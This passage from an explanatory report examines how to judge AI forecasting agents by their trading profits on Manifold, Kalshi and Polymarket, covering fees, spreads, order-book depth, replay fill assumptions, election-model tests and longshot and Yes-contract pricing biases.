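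An AI forecaster can also profit by trading against badly written programs, which is little evidence of good judgement. Programs placed about 18% of the purchases not made by the creator in those markets. Rasooly and Rozzi note that many Manifold bots look for pricing mistakes, but some bots make mistakes themselves. In a separate sample of 6,150 markets that users had opened about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday, Chen and colleagues found that automated orders moved prices 1.5 percentage points away from the eventual outcome on average.

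Market creators on Manifold have an advantage because they usually decide how their own markets resolve. In the markets about users' own futures, creators' orders accounted for 38% of the price movement toward the outcome, compared with 9% in markets on outside events. Terminator2 created a market about profitable AI agents, bet Yes on it, and will also resolve it. An evaluator should leave out any market that the bot or its owner created.

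A bot may also copy its forecasts from a real-money exchange. Terminator2's software compares Manifold's prices with those on other platforms and flags differences of more than ten points. A bot that bet toward Polymarket's price whenever Manifold's lagged behind might well make a profit, but that profit would come from the judgement of Polymarket's traders.

Manifold publishes a record of every order, so an evaluator can check much of this, but the evaluator has to distinguish orders from trades. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of purchases came from orders that were partly filled before traders canceled them. Dropping canceled orders would therefore miss real gains and losses.

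### Whether play-money prices are accurate

Beating Manifold's prices would be more impressive if they were as accurate as Kalshi's real-money prices. In a classic study, *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared two exchanges on 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003. TradeSports used real money, while NewsFutures used play money and let its richest players bid for a few small prizes each month. They recorded each exchange's last price before noon on the day of the game.

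The two exchanges were equally accurate, with Brier scores that both work out to 0.219. The researchers also entered each exchange's prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th.

Based on the published standard errors, the two exchanges' Brier scores could differ by about 0.03 in either direction, but that margin assumes their errors are independent. Both exchanges covered the same games, and their prices differed by only 3.4 points on average. A game-by-game comparison would probably narrow the margin to less than 0.01, so the case for a tie is stronger than the published table suggests.

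Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also simulated trading on each exchange using the other's prices as forecasts. Trading at TradeSports prices based on NewsFutures forecasts earned 4.8%, and the reverse earned 8.0%. Each exchange's prices apparently reflected some information that the other's did not, although the researchers assumed that every trade would go through at the last price.

Football may be an unusually favorable case for play money, because newspapers analyze the teams and bookmakers publish odds. *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events outside sports. *Incentives In Prediction Markets* (Wolk and Peeters, 2012) found that play-money and real-money prices often did not move together in four markets on the 2008 US presidential election. This means that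 prices were not simply copied from one kind of market to the other, but it doesn't show which kind was more accurate.

Servan-Schreiber (2026) argues in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that play money works for politics too. He reports that the exchange Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair on four political events in 2016 and 2017, including Brexit and Donald Trump's election. He runs Hypermind and chose the comparison, which covers many daily prices but only four outcomes.

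In Chen and colleagues' sample of Manifold markets on outside events, final prices overstated the chance of Yes by only 0.9 percentage points on average, and their Brier score was 0.049. That score can't be compared with the 0.219 for football, because the final price on Manifold often comes after the answer is nearly known. Only 17% of the markets in the sample ended with a price between 20% and 80%.

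Prices were much less accurate in the markets about users' own futures, with a Brier score of 0.105. Markets that ended between 20% and 80% resolved Yes 9.4 percentage points less often than their prices implied. A bot could exploit this by buying No whenever a question begins with "Will I".

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how well Manifold's traders correct a wrong price. They placed random bets in 817 markets, moving some prices up by five percentage points and others down by five, and left a third group alone. The effect faded but was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered more in markets with more traders and in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The results were broadly similar in a smaller follow-up on markets whose currency users could redeem for dollars, so the slow correction probably has more to do with thin trading than with play money.

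Evaluators who study past Manifold markets can easily introduce errors by selecting markets using information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reported that early prices were about eight points too high, after excluding markets that ended with fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week. A reader pointed out that nobody could have known either fact when the price was recorded, and the writer agreed to take the post down. He also found that Manifold replaces a market's scheduled closing date with the actual one if it resolves early. An evaluator selecting markets by closing date should therefore save the scheduled date when the forecast is made.

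### Cheap trials and weak opponents

Manifold is well suited to testing forecasts on many different questions. At the exchange rate during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, 100 mana to the dollar, the 913 bets in the Motley Bot Challenge would have cost about $9, and running the model can easily cost more. The markets were also chosen at random, so the bot couldn't specialize in a few easy ones.

The same low stakes mean that a successful bot has faced little serious competition. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the typical market on outside events attracted 12 traders besides its creator. Together, those 12 spent about 1,500 mana on shares, or $15 at the same rate. Rankings, reputation and charitable donations also motivate Manifold's users. When the site announced in April 2024 that mana would soon be worth a tenth as much to charities, the number of donations to its most popular fund rose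 more than a hundredfold within a week. But the chance to win $15 gives nobody a financial reason to buy the expensive data or fast servers that professional traders use on Kalshi.

A profit on Manifold can't show that a bot would make money against well-funded opponents. When Polymarket or Kalshi has the same question, an evaluator can record its price at the time of the forecast and calculate the bot's Brier advantage over both that price and Manifold's. If the bot beats Manifold's price but not Polymarket's, its profit probably came from Manifold's thin trading.

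## Counting fees, spreads and shallow markets

On Kalshi and Polymarket, a taker pays half the spread and often a fee, and a large order costs more per contract than a small one. These costs can turn a correct forecast into a loss.

### What Kalshi and Polymarket charge

Kalshi's fee for takers depends on the price of the contract. In the schedule that Kalshi filed with the CFTC in September 2022, the fee is

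0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. There is no fee at settlement. InGame (2026), a trade publication, lists the same formula as of September 1, 2026. A taker who buys 100 contracts pays $1.75 if they cost 50 cents each, and $0.63 if they cost 10 or 90 cents. 0xinsider's *kalshi fees explained* gives the same amounts and says they match Kalshi's schedule of February 5, 2026.

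The fee per contract is highest for contracts priced at 50 cents, but the fee per dollar spent is highest for cheap contracts. The fee is 6.3% of the purchase at 10 cents, 3.5% at 50 cents and 0.7% at 90 cents. Under the one-dollar rule, an agent that tends to buy longshots therefore pays more in fees than one that tends to buy favorites.

Very small orders can cost even more. According to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange rounds most balances down to a whole cent after each trade and refunds the excess only across trades in the same order. An agent that buys 100 contracts at 10 cents each pays 63 cents in fees if it places one order, but a dollar if it places 100 orders for one contract each.

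Kalshi's fees vary by market. Kalshi's *Fees* explains that special events such as elections may have their own rates, and that makers pay a fee in only some markets. That fee is a quarter of the taker fee, according to Oddpool, a website for prediction-market traders. Markets on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 charge half the standard rate, and a few markets charge nothing. Kalshi can also override the fee for a single event, according to its *Get Event Fee Changes*. An evaluator who simulates trades therefore needs to look up the fee that applied to each market on the day of the trade. Allium's *series fee changes* is a log of these changes going back to October 2025.

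Polymarket's international exchange uses the same formula but replaces Kalshi's 0.07 with a different rate for each category. Makers pay no fees. Polymarket changed many of its rates at the end of November 20, 2026.

| Category | Taker rate until November 20, 2026 | Taker rate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Other politics | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Economics, culture and weather | 0.05 | 0.01 |
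| Sports | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Finance and tech | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Bitcoin markets lasting 5 or 15 minutes | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Other cryptocurrency markets | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Geopolitics | 0 | 0 |

Polymarket US charged 0.05 in every category as of September 2026, according to InGame.

Polymarket charged almost no fees until early 2026, when it introduced them on 15-minute cryptocurrency markets. It extended them to most other categories on March 30, according to Oddpool. PolyBench left out fees, which was mostly accurate when it recorded its markets in February, but the same trades would earn less today. At a fee rate of 0.05, a taker who buys at 70 cents pays 1.5 cents per dollar spent, and Gemini 3 Flash earned only 4.1 cents per dollar before confidence weighting.

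Fees may also help explain why the models in Prediction Arena lost much more on Kalshi than on Polymarket. Their trades on Polymarket ended on March 9, three weeks before most of its fees began. On Kalshi, they paid up to 1.75 cents per contract when they bought, and again when they sold early.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a Kalshi market has a bid of 0.48 and an ask of 0.52, so the midpoint is 0.50. An agent that buys one Yes contract pays 52 cents plus a fee of 0.07 × 0.52 × 0.48, or about 1.75 cents. The agent therefore breaks even on average only if the event has a 53.75% chance.

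If the agent correctly puts the chance at 53%, it loses about three quarters of a cent per contract on average. A simulation that let it buy at the midpoint without a fee would show a profit of three cents.

The same costs apply to No, which also has an ask of 0.52 in this market, so buying No makes money only if the chance of Yes is below 46.25%. An agent whose forecast falls between 46.25% and 53.75% should therefore not bet, even if its forecast is more accurate than the midpoint. Suppose the true chance in every such market is three points from the midpoint, and an agent forecasts it exactly. The agent's expected Brier score would be better than the midpoint's by 0.0009 per question, but it would never find a profitable bet as a taker.

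| Exchange and market | Taker rate | Fee on a 52-cent contract | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalshi, standard rate | 0.07 | 1.75¢ | 0.5375 |
| Polymarket, elections or sports | 0.05 | 1.25¢ | 0.5325 |
| Polymarket, economics or weather | 0.01 | 0.25¢ | 0.5225 |
| Polymarket, geopolitics | 0 | 0¢ | 0.5200 |

The Polymarket rows use the rates that Polymarket lists after the November change.

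In a thin market, the spread usually costs more than the fee. InGame puts typical spreads at one or two cents in busy markets and five to ten cents or more in obscure ones. If the midpoint is 0.50 and the spread is ten cents, the agent pays 55 cents for Yes, and Kalshi's fee raises its break-even probability to about 0.567.

Selling before settlement adds a second fee and the other half of the spread. An agent that buys at 52 cents and sells at 48 cents loses four cents to the spread and 3.5 cents to fees, which together are 14% of the purchase price.

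Small changes in fees can also make a profitable strategy unprofitable. Some bots made steady profits on Polymarket's 15-minute cryptocurrency markets by trading before prices reflected the news. The exchange then introduced fees on these markets that reached about 3.15% on a 50-cent contract, more than the bots typically earned on a trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*. Two agents with identical skill could therefore have very different profits if one traded before the change and the other after it.

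An agent can avoid paying the spread by posting its own bid at 0.48, but the order may never fill. Avoiding the spread is one reason makers can earn more than takers.

### Money locked up until settlement

Money tied up in a contract could have earned interest elsewhere. Suppose a Kalshi contract costs 90 cents and the event has a 93% chance of happening. After the fee, the average profit is about 2.4 cents, a return of 2.6%. That return is excellent if the market settles next week, but a savings account might pay more over a year.

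Kalshi partly makes up for this by paying interest on money in open positions. InGame gives the rate as 3.25% in one place and about 4% in another. Polymarket pays no interest. If an agent could earn 3.25% elsewhere, holding a Polymarket election contract for a year raises the break-even probability in the example above from 0.5325 to about 0.55.

Interest can also make an agent look like a good forecaster. If savings accounts pay 4%, a contract that everyone is certain will pay a dollar in a year might trade at about 96 cents on an exchange that pays no interest, because 96 cents in savings would also grow to about a dollar. An agent that buys the contract makes about 4% over the year without any forecasting skill. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting what the same cash would have earned in a savings account.

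The time markets take to settle also limits how many bets an account can make. A $10,000 account that puts $100 into each market can hold 100 positions at a time, so it can place 5,200 bets a year if every market settles in a week, but only 100 if every market takes a year. A simulation that adds up one-dollar bets doesn't have this limit, so it can overstate how much a real account would earn from slow markets.

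### Why a return on $100 doesn't carry over to $100,000

To see how quickly the price can rise with the size of an order, suppose the order book for a Kalshi market contains these offers to sell Yes:

- 200 contracts at $0.52
- 300 at $0.54
- 500 at $0.57
- 1,000 at $0.62
- 2,000 at $0.70

An agent correctly believes that the event has a 60% chance. The table shows what happens as it buys more.

| Contracts bought | Price of the last one | Average price | Total cost with fees | Average profit | Return |
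| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | $0.52 | $0.520 | $107 | +$12.51 | +11.6% |
| 500 | $0.54 | $0.532 | $275 | +$25.29 | +9.2% |
| 1,000 | $0.57 | $0.551 | $568 | +$31.71 | +5.6% |
| 2,000 | $0.62 | $0.586 | $1,205 | −$4.78 | −0.4% |
| 4,000 | $0.70 | $0.643 | $2,634 | −$234.18 | −8.9% |

The agent does best by buying 1,000 contracts and stopping. It shouldn't buy any at 62 cents, because each one is worth only 60 cents on average. This mistake is easy to miss from the average price. An agent that buys 2,000 contracts pays an average of less than 59 cents but loses money after fees, when it could have made $31.71 by stopping at 1,000.

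In a simulation with a $100 stake, the return would be 11.6%. On $100,000, that would be $11,600, but the agent can't make an average profit of more than about $32 in this market. To invest $100,000 at a return of 5.6%, it would need about 176 markets like this one, with the same edge in each. It could also wait for new offers at 52 cents, but other traders may notice the buying and ask for more.

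Some markets are much deeper than the example in the table. *kalshi fees*, by River Markets, a vendor of trading services, describes an order for 50,000 contracts on Kalshi. The average price was only 0.11 cents above the best ask, adding about $55 to the cost of the order. The taker fee was $598, compared with $155 for an order that waited for other traders to accept it. The fee therefore cost far more than the limited depth of the book, but a typical question about weather or a local election may be closer to the example in the table.

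Evaluators can check how well a strategy scales by repeating the simulation with larger stakes, as Cheng and colleagues did for PolyBench. They should report the profit in dollars as well as the percentage return. A strategy that returns 50% but only works with stakes up to $200 is of little use to a trader, though it may still interest someone studying the forecasts.

### How a replay decides which orders fill

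An evaluator can estimate these costs by replaying a recording of the order book. If an agent places an order to buy immediately, the replay can fill it from the cheapest recorded offers, as PolyBench did.

It's harder to say what would have happened to an order that waits in the book. Suppose the agent posts a bid for 100 contracts at 48 cents, and other traders already have bids for 300 contracts at that price. Exchanges usually fill the oldest orders first, so the agent's bid waits behind the earlier ones. If the recording shows that traders later sold 350 contracts at 48 cents, the first 300 go to the earlier bidders and the agent gets 50. A cruder simulator might fill all 100 as soon as the price touched 48 cents.

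PredictionMarketBench supports both kinds of order. In one mode, every order must trade immediately. In the other, an order can wait in a queue behind the volume already on display, and the simulator uses recorded trades to determine when its turn comes. Arora and Malpani ran their language model with the "trade only" queue setting, which suggests that the queue moves forward only when a trade occurs. In reality, some of the traders ahead would cancel, so this rule would fill too few orders. If 200 of the 300 contracts ahead of the agent had been cancelled, it would have bought all 100.

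Other simplifications can make a replay overstate the agent's profit. The recorded traders can't react to the agent's trades. If the agent buys all 200 contracts offered at 52 cents, the next snapshot of the order book may still contain them, because nobody bought them in the recording. Unless the simulator tracks what the agent has already bought, the agent can buy the same contracts repeatedly.

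The best offers may also be gone by the time a language model has answered. A careful replay would fill the order from the book as it stood when the answer arrived. Arora and Malpani acknowledge that their simulator doesn't model delays or other traders' reactions.

Since nobody can know which orders would have filled, an evaluator could run the replay under both a strict fill rule and a generous one. The fill assumptions probably don't explain the profit if the agent makes money under both rules, but they might if it makes money only under the generous one.

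### Three agents in PredictionMarketBench

Arora and Malpani tested three agents on four Kalshi events from January 2026. The events were the price of Bitcoin on one day, the high temperature in New York, college football, and an NFL game between Buffalo and Jacksonville. Each agent started each event with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes.

At each step, the random agent had a 10% chance of buying one to three contracts in a randomly chosen market. The language model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Its instructions explained the fees, recommended waiting orders, and told it to trade only when it saw a clear advantage.

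The last agent followed a standard price-pattern rule called Bollinger Bands. It calculated the average and standard deviation of the last 20 midpoints, then bought when the price fell about two standard deviations below the average and sold when it rose about two above. The agent was betting that unusual price movements would reverse, without forecasting the football, Bitcoin or weather outcomes themselves.

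| Event | Random agent | GPT-4.1 nano | Price-pattern rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin price | −$2.89 | −$64.79 | +$64.10 |
| New York temperature | −$0.75 | +$7.49 | +$0.87 |
| College football | +$0.62 | −$34.07 | $0.00 |
| NFL game | −$2.11 | −$19.25 | +$1.71 |
| Total | −$5.13 | −$110.62 | +$66.68 |
| Contracts traded | 83 | 2,077 | 714 |

GPT-4.1 nano lost about 22 times as much as the random agent, but it traded 25 times as many contracts, so it lost less per contract (5.3 cents, compared with 6.2 cents). Its larger total loss therefore comes from how much it traded, as Arora and Malpani also point out, and doesn't show that the model chose worse bets than chance.

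Fees explain at most about a third of the model's loss. If it had paid the maximum taker fee on every contract, fees would have totaled about $36. Much of the rest of the loss came from holding contracts that settled against it. In the Bitcoin markets, its account at one point fell 36% below its peak but recovered most of that drop by the end.

The results are also weak evidence of forecasting ability. At each step, the model received its cash and positions, the best bids and asks, and the time left until settlement. It could look up more market data but had no news or weather forecasts. With only this information, a person would also have struggled to find a reason to disagree with the price.

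The price-pattern rule made 96% of its profit on Bitcoin. It mostly used waiting orders, so its profit depends heavily on the simulator's assumptions about the queue.

Four events can show that the simulator works and that an agent can lose money in it, but they are too few to rank the agents. All 23 Bitcoin markets depended on a single Bitcoin price. The price-pattern rule beat GPT-4.1 nano in three of the four events, but if each event were a coin toss between two equally good agents, one or the other would win at least three about 62% of the time. Arora and Malpani also warn that developers who keep adjusting their agents to these four events will overfit to those events.

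### Election models tested by profit

Human forecasters and statistical models can also be tested for profitability. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested three models that forecast the 2024 US elections from polls: Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist. They asked whether someone trading on a model's forecasts could have made money on Kalshi, which supplied trading data for the study.

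Their simulated trader compares the model's forecast with Kalshi's price once a day in each contest and buys one contract on the side priced below the model's forecast. If the model's forecast is a 50% chance for the Republican and Kalshi's price is 57 cents, the trader buys the Democrat at 43 cents. This resembles the one-dollar rule, but the trader buys one contract instead of spending one dollar. The returns below are per dollar staked, before fees.

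| Forecaster the trader believed | National race | Seven battleground states | All state contracts | Nineteen Senate races | House districts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silver Bulletin | −92% | | | | |
| FiveThirtyEight | −92% | −83% | −8% | +5% | +58% |
| The Economist | −100% | −50% | −1% | −7% | |
| Polymarket's price | +73% | +49% | +11% | +5% | 0% |

None of the models made money in any group of presidential contests. Their Brier scores were also worse than Kalshi's. In the national race, Kalshi scored 0.185 and the models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

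Crane and Strumpf call Kalshi's advantage decisive, but the national race had only one outcome. The Economist's forecast stayed below Kalshi's price for Donald Trump, so the trader bought Kamala Harris contracts every day and lost everything when Trump won. If Harris had won, the same purchases would have more than doubled the trader's money. Over the final month, Kalshi gave Trump an average chance of about 57%, while the models gave him 50% or 51%. Trump's victory was about 1.14 times as likely under Kalshi's forecast as under a forecast of 50%, which is very weak evidence that Kalshi was right. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent races would, since Trump won all of them.

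A trader who believed Polymarket's prices and traded at Kalshi would have earned 73% before fees and the spread. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged only 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's, but that was enough because the trader usually bought the winner. At Kalshi's standard fee and a two-cent spread, buying Trump would have cost about 2.7 cents more than the midpoint. On a day with the average price gap, the trader would have expected to lose money and stayed out.

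The one clear success for a model came in 24 U.S. House districts. FiveThirtyEight had a Brier score of 0.192, against Kalshi's 0.241, and was more accurate in 20 of the 24 districts. A trader who believed its forecasts earned 58 cents per dollar on those districts and 32 cents per dollar on the market for control of the House.

These districts were thinly traded. Kalshi opened the contracts on October 31, less than a week before the election, and they attracted $236,000 in total, less than $10,000 per district, compared with $47.5 million for the state presidential contracts. Crane and Strumpf suggest that traders had little reason to correct the House prices because they could win so little money, but they also say the sample is too small to tell this explanation apart from a bad week for the market. In the Senate races, which attracted about 40 times as much money as the House districts,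 the models had no such advantage.

It would have been hard to make much money from FiveThirtyEight's House forecasts. The trader bought 139 contracts, one per district on each day of trading. If they cost about 50 cents each, the trader invested around $70 and earned around $40. Kalshi's fee and a ten-cent spread would have cut the return from 58% to about 39%, so small bets might still have been profitable. But a trader with $100,000 would have needed to make over 40% of all the purchases in these districts, and prices would have moved long before then.

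Crane and Strumpf also describe an earlier study, by Crane and Vinson, of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the 2020 election. A trader who followed those forecasts on PredictIt, another exchange, would have profited only on contracts whose outcome was nearly certain. PredictIt's fees and its limits on how much each trader could invest kept the prices of these contracts below a dollar. PredictIt was more accurate than FiveThirtyEight in contests where the result was in doubt.

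The rules could create such a profit when a contract that is nearly certain to pay $1 trades at 95 cents. On most exchanges, a large trader would buy until the price was close to a dollar. PredictIt capped each trader at $850 per contract, so no single trader could do this, and fees reduced the profit from trying. A simulated trader that pays no fees earns the full five cents when the contract pays out. Any forecaster that can recognize a near-certainty would earn the same profit, so the test doesn't distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

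## Correcting for overpriced longshots and overpriced Yes contracts

Some pricing errors are common enough that a trader can profit from them without knowing anything about a particular event. On Kalshi, cheap contracts have tended to be overpriced, and so have Yes contracts on whether a named person or company will do something. An agent that avoids both may look like a good forecaster just by following a rule, so an evaluator needs to know how much the rule would have earned by itself.

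### Possible causes of the favorite-longshot bias

The favorite-longshot bias is the tendency of cheap contracts to be overpriced and expensive ones to be fairly priced or underpriced. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, trace the evidence back to a 1976 study of British horse racing, where bettors overvalued horses unlikely to win.

The simplest explanation is that people overestimate small probabilities. Another, from the economist Hyun Song Shin, is that bookmakers offer worse odds on longshots to protect themselves from customers with inside information. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that this can't happen on Kalshi, where anyone can post an offer and nobody has the power to set the odds.

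A longshot can also stay overpriced because correcting the price means buying No, which ties up money that could earn interest. If savings accounts pay 4%, a No contract with a 99% chance of paying a dollar in a year is worth about 95 cents today, so Yes can stay near five cents despite its 1% chance of paying. Page and Clemen (2013) modeled this effect and tested it on markets lasting more than a month. The effect should be much smaller in a market that closes within days.

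### Returns on Kalshi by price

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They selected 46,282 Yes contracts that had at least $1,000 of trading and stayed open for at least a day. For each, they recorded the last price before the market closed and up to ten earlier prices at 24-hour intervals. Counting both sides of each trade gave them 313,972 purchase prices from only 12,403 separate events.

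More expensive contracts won more often, and prices became more accurate as markets neared their close. But buyers of contracts costing ten cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit on average, and the profit was statistically significant above 70 cents.

Bürgi and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a five-cent contract that wins 3% of the time and a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time. Before fees, buyers of the first lose 40% on average, and buyers of the second gain about 3%. The prices are off by two and three cents respectively, but two cents is a large share of a five-cent purchase.

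Before fees, the average return across all the contracts was −20%, even though Yes and No buyers only exchange money with each other. The average can be negative because it gives every contract the same weight, whatever its price. If Yes costs five cents and wins 3% of the time, the Yes buyer loses 40% on average and the No buyer gains 2.1%. The average of those two returns is −19%.

The one-dollar rule weights bets in the same way. An agent that chose its side by flipping a coin and spent a dollar on each bet would have lost about 20 cents per dollar on these contracts. Had it bought one contract per bet instead, it would have broken even on average before fees. Prophet Arena used the one-dollar rule on Kalshi markets, so the longshot bias may account for some of its models' losses. That bias also makes a bet like o3-mini's on Toronto FC, at 11 cents, a poor one unless the agent has a good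 reason for it.

Makers lost 9.64% on average and takers lost 31.46% after fees, which Kalshi then charged only to takers. The two figures average −20.6%, barely worse than the return before fees, so fees explain little of the gap between makers and takers. (In the 2025 version of the paper, Bürgi and colleagues assumed that both sides paid fees and calculated −22%.) Takers bought 57% of the contracts costing ten cents or less, and they also did worse than makers at similar prices. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

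Bürgi and colleagues found the bias in markets at every level of trading volume and in every year, although it seemed weaker in 2025.

### Why takers do worse on longshots

To explain these returns, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about each event and, on average, overestimate unlikely outcomes. If the true chance is q, the average trader believes it is

q + β(0.5 − q)

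where β measures the strength of the error. They use a β of 0.09, so the average trader gives a 5% chance about 9% and a 95% chance about 91%.

Each trader then decides whether to accept an existing offer or post one and wait. Suppose the best ask for Yes is ten cents, the best bid is six cents, and a new bid at six cents has a 60% chance of being filled. A trader who believes the event has probability p expects to make p − 0.106 by buying immediately, including the fee, and 0.6(p − 0.06) by posting the bid. Buying immediately is better only if p is above about 17.6%. The traders who pay ten cents are therefore those with the highest estimates, which are far too high if the event is a real longshot.

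Disagreement alone doesn't reproduce the data. If β is zero, makers in the model earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, whereas real makers lost money on them. The best-fitting versions all had β between 0.06 and 0.12. Bürgi and colleagues chose these values to match the returns, so the good fit shows that a small shared error can produce the pattern but doesn't rule out other causes.

They suggest three reasons why other traders hadn't removed the bias. The markets were small, the returns on individual contracts varied enormously, and people may not have known about it. If ignorance was the main reason, the bias may shrink now that the research is public.

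### Yes contracts on named people and companies

Bartlett and O'Hara analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades from July 2021 to March 2026. They compared single-name markets, which depend on one person or company (for example, "Will Jeff Bezos attend the Super Bowl?"), with broad-based markets, such as those on inflation, share indexes and the price of Bitcoin.

In single-name markets, Yes purchases made up 60.9% of taker volume, but only 32.5% of those purchases, by volume, were in markets that settled Yes. The low win rate doesn't by itself prove that Yes was overpriced.

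Bartlett and O'Hara compared outcomes with the average Yes price in each market over the first 80% of its trading life, giving every market equal weight. They left out the last 20% because prices move toward zero or a dollar as the answer becomes clear. Across 6,386 single-name markets, the average Yes price was 4.5 percentage points higher than the share that settled Yes. The gap was widest in the middle of the price range, where contracts priced in the forties settled Yes 37% of the time, 8.6 points less often than their prices implied. In broad-based markets, the average gap was 0.2 points.

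A press article, *Better To Bet On 'No' In Order To Win Money At Kalshi* (Edelstein, 2026), reported from an earlier version of the paper that contracts priced around 46% settled Yes only 21% of the time. The version of July 2, 2026 doesn't contain that figure. Its result for the same part of the price range is the 37% above.

The difference may come from how the two versions weight markets. In another part of the July paper, Bartlett and O'Hara divide trading into $500 blocks, so a busy market counts many times. Single-name blocks priced between 30 and 70 cents settled Yes only about 24% to 30% of the time. A few busy markets can shift these figures a lot, since 41 markets on who would attend the Super Bowl account for 15% of all single-name contracts traded. One of them, on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend, traded at around 77 cents from its opening until the day of the game,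 and he didn't attend.

A Wall Street Journal analysis that Bartlett and O'Hara cite also supports the smaller error. In more than 35,000 markets on whether someone would mention a certain word or phrase, Yes bets at 50% won about 40% of the time. An evaluator correcting for this bias should therefore use 37% rather than 21%.

Overpriced Yes contracts and overpriced longshots are different problems. An 80-cent Yes contract is a good purchase if only longshots are overpriced, but a bad one if Yes contracts are overpriced at every price. Bürgi and colleagues fitted straight lines to the average profit on Yes contracts at each price, and the lines show both patterns. The table converts these lines into estimated chances of winning.

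| Price of Yes | All categories | Cryptocurrency | Entertainment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5¢ | 3.4% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 20¢ | 18.9% | 19.2% | 17.6% |
| 50¢ | 50.0% | 51.0% | 48.2% |
| 80¢ | 81.0% | 82.7% | 78.8% |
| 95¢ | 96.5% | 98.6% | 94.1% |

Cryptocurrency shows the usual longshot bias. In entertainment, the line implies that Yes is overpriced throughout the range, although the line's slope is uncertain. Bartlett and O'Hara similarly found an average Yes gap of 3.1 points in entertainment, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 points in politics, sports and weather.

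The Yes bias has also changed over time. In single-name markets, takers chose the losing side no more often than expected by chance in 2023 and most of 2024, but from late 2024 they did so increasingly often. The longshot bias depends on who is trading. In *Informed Trading in Prediction Markets*, a student thesis on Kalshi's markets about what people will say, Delvecchio (2026) found a strong longshot bias in contracts without informed traders. In contracts with informed traders, the bias was much smaller, and it reversed at high prices.

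### Whether Polymarket has the same biases

The evidence on longshots from Polymarket is mixed. Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther studied 124 million trades and found a bias toward Yes but no general longshot bias, according to the summary in *Literature Readings: Prediction Markets*, an online reading list. The same list describes a study by Pat Akey and colleagues in which longshot betting drove small traders' losses. Both findings could be right, since small traders may choose worse longshots than other traders or pay higher prices for them.

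*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined Kalshi and Polymarket together and found that pricing errors depend on the subject. Political prices were too close to 50%, so longshots were overpriced and favorites underpriced, while sports prices were nearly accurate. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a forum post about 7,661 markets, reports that some events in the middle of the price range were underpriced, but that result is based on 29 markets and could easily be noise.

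Some cheap contracts on Polymarket have been very profitable. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by a group of anti-corruption researchers called ACDC, covers 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and March 2026. Among bets of at least $2,500 on contracts costing 35 cents or less, 14% won. That doesn't show whether the contracts were overpriced, because they could cost anything up to 35 cents. But in markets on military and defense events, 52% of these bets won. Bets of equal size with that success rate would have returned at least 48% before costs.

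ACDC treats this as a possible sign of insider trading, partly because successful longshot bets became more common shortly before these markets resolved. Many of the bets may also have been on the same few events. Even so, a trader who always bought favorites in these markets would often have been selling to people who knew more. An evaluator therefore shouldn't apply a correction estimated on Kalshi to Polymarket, or one estimated on sports markets to markets about war.

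### How a simple rule can beat a better-informed agent

Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated events, and Yes costs five cents for each. As in the example from Bürgi and colleagues, 3% of contracts at that price win. An informed agent can separate the 500 events with a 4.5% chance from the 500 with a 1.5% chance. It correctly forecasts 1.5% for the less likely group but forecasts 5.5% for the other, which is one percentage point too high. A second agent buys No on every event without reading the questions. Both spend $1 on each market and, for simplicity, pay no spread or fees.

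| | Informed agent | Always No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average profit on the 500 likelier events | −$50.00 | +$2.63 |
| Average profit on the 500 less likely events | +$18.42 | +$18.42 |
| Total | −$31.58 | +$21.05 |

The informed agent loses 3.2% of its money while the rule gains 2.1%, even though the agent is the better forecaster. The agent's expected Brier score is 0.0289, compared with 0.0295 for the market price and 0.0291 for someone who knew about the bias and forecast 3% every time. The agent loses money because its one-point error puts its forecast for the more likely group just above the price, so it buys 500 overpriced longshots.

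With Kalshi's standard taker fee, the agent would lose about 6%, and the rule would still gain 1.7%. But the agent could easily beat the rule in a single trial. It would need 26 of its longshots to win, and the expected number is 22.5.

Always buying No would earn more in the middle of the single-name range. If Yes costs 45.6 cents and wins 37% of the time, a No contract at 54.4 cents returns about 16% on average. Bartlett and O'Hara estimate that takers pay about three cents more than the midpoint, and Kalshi's fee would add almost two, so a taker's return would be around 7%.

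Makers don't pay the spread, but they face more risk. In 14,988 single-name markets, selling Yes to every taker who wanted to buy it would have earned $9.91 million before fees, or $661 per market. Bartlett and O'Hara found that the strategy's worst losses all came from markets that settled Yes, often after informed traders had bought. Profits varied so much that the average is only about 2.3 standard errors above zero, even assuming the markets are independent.

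### Removing the biases from the score

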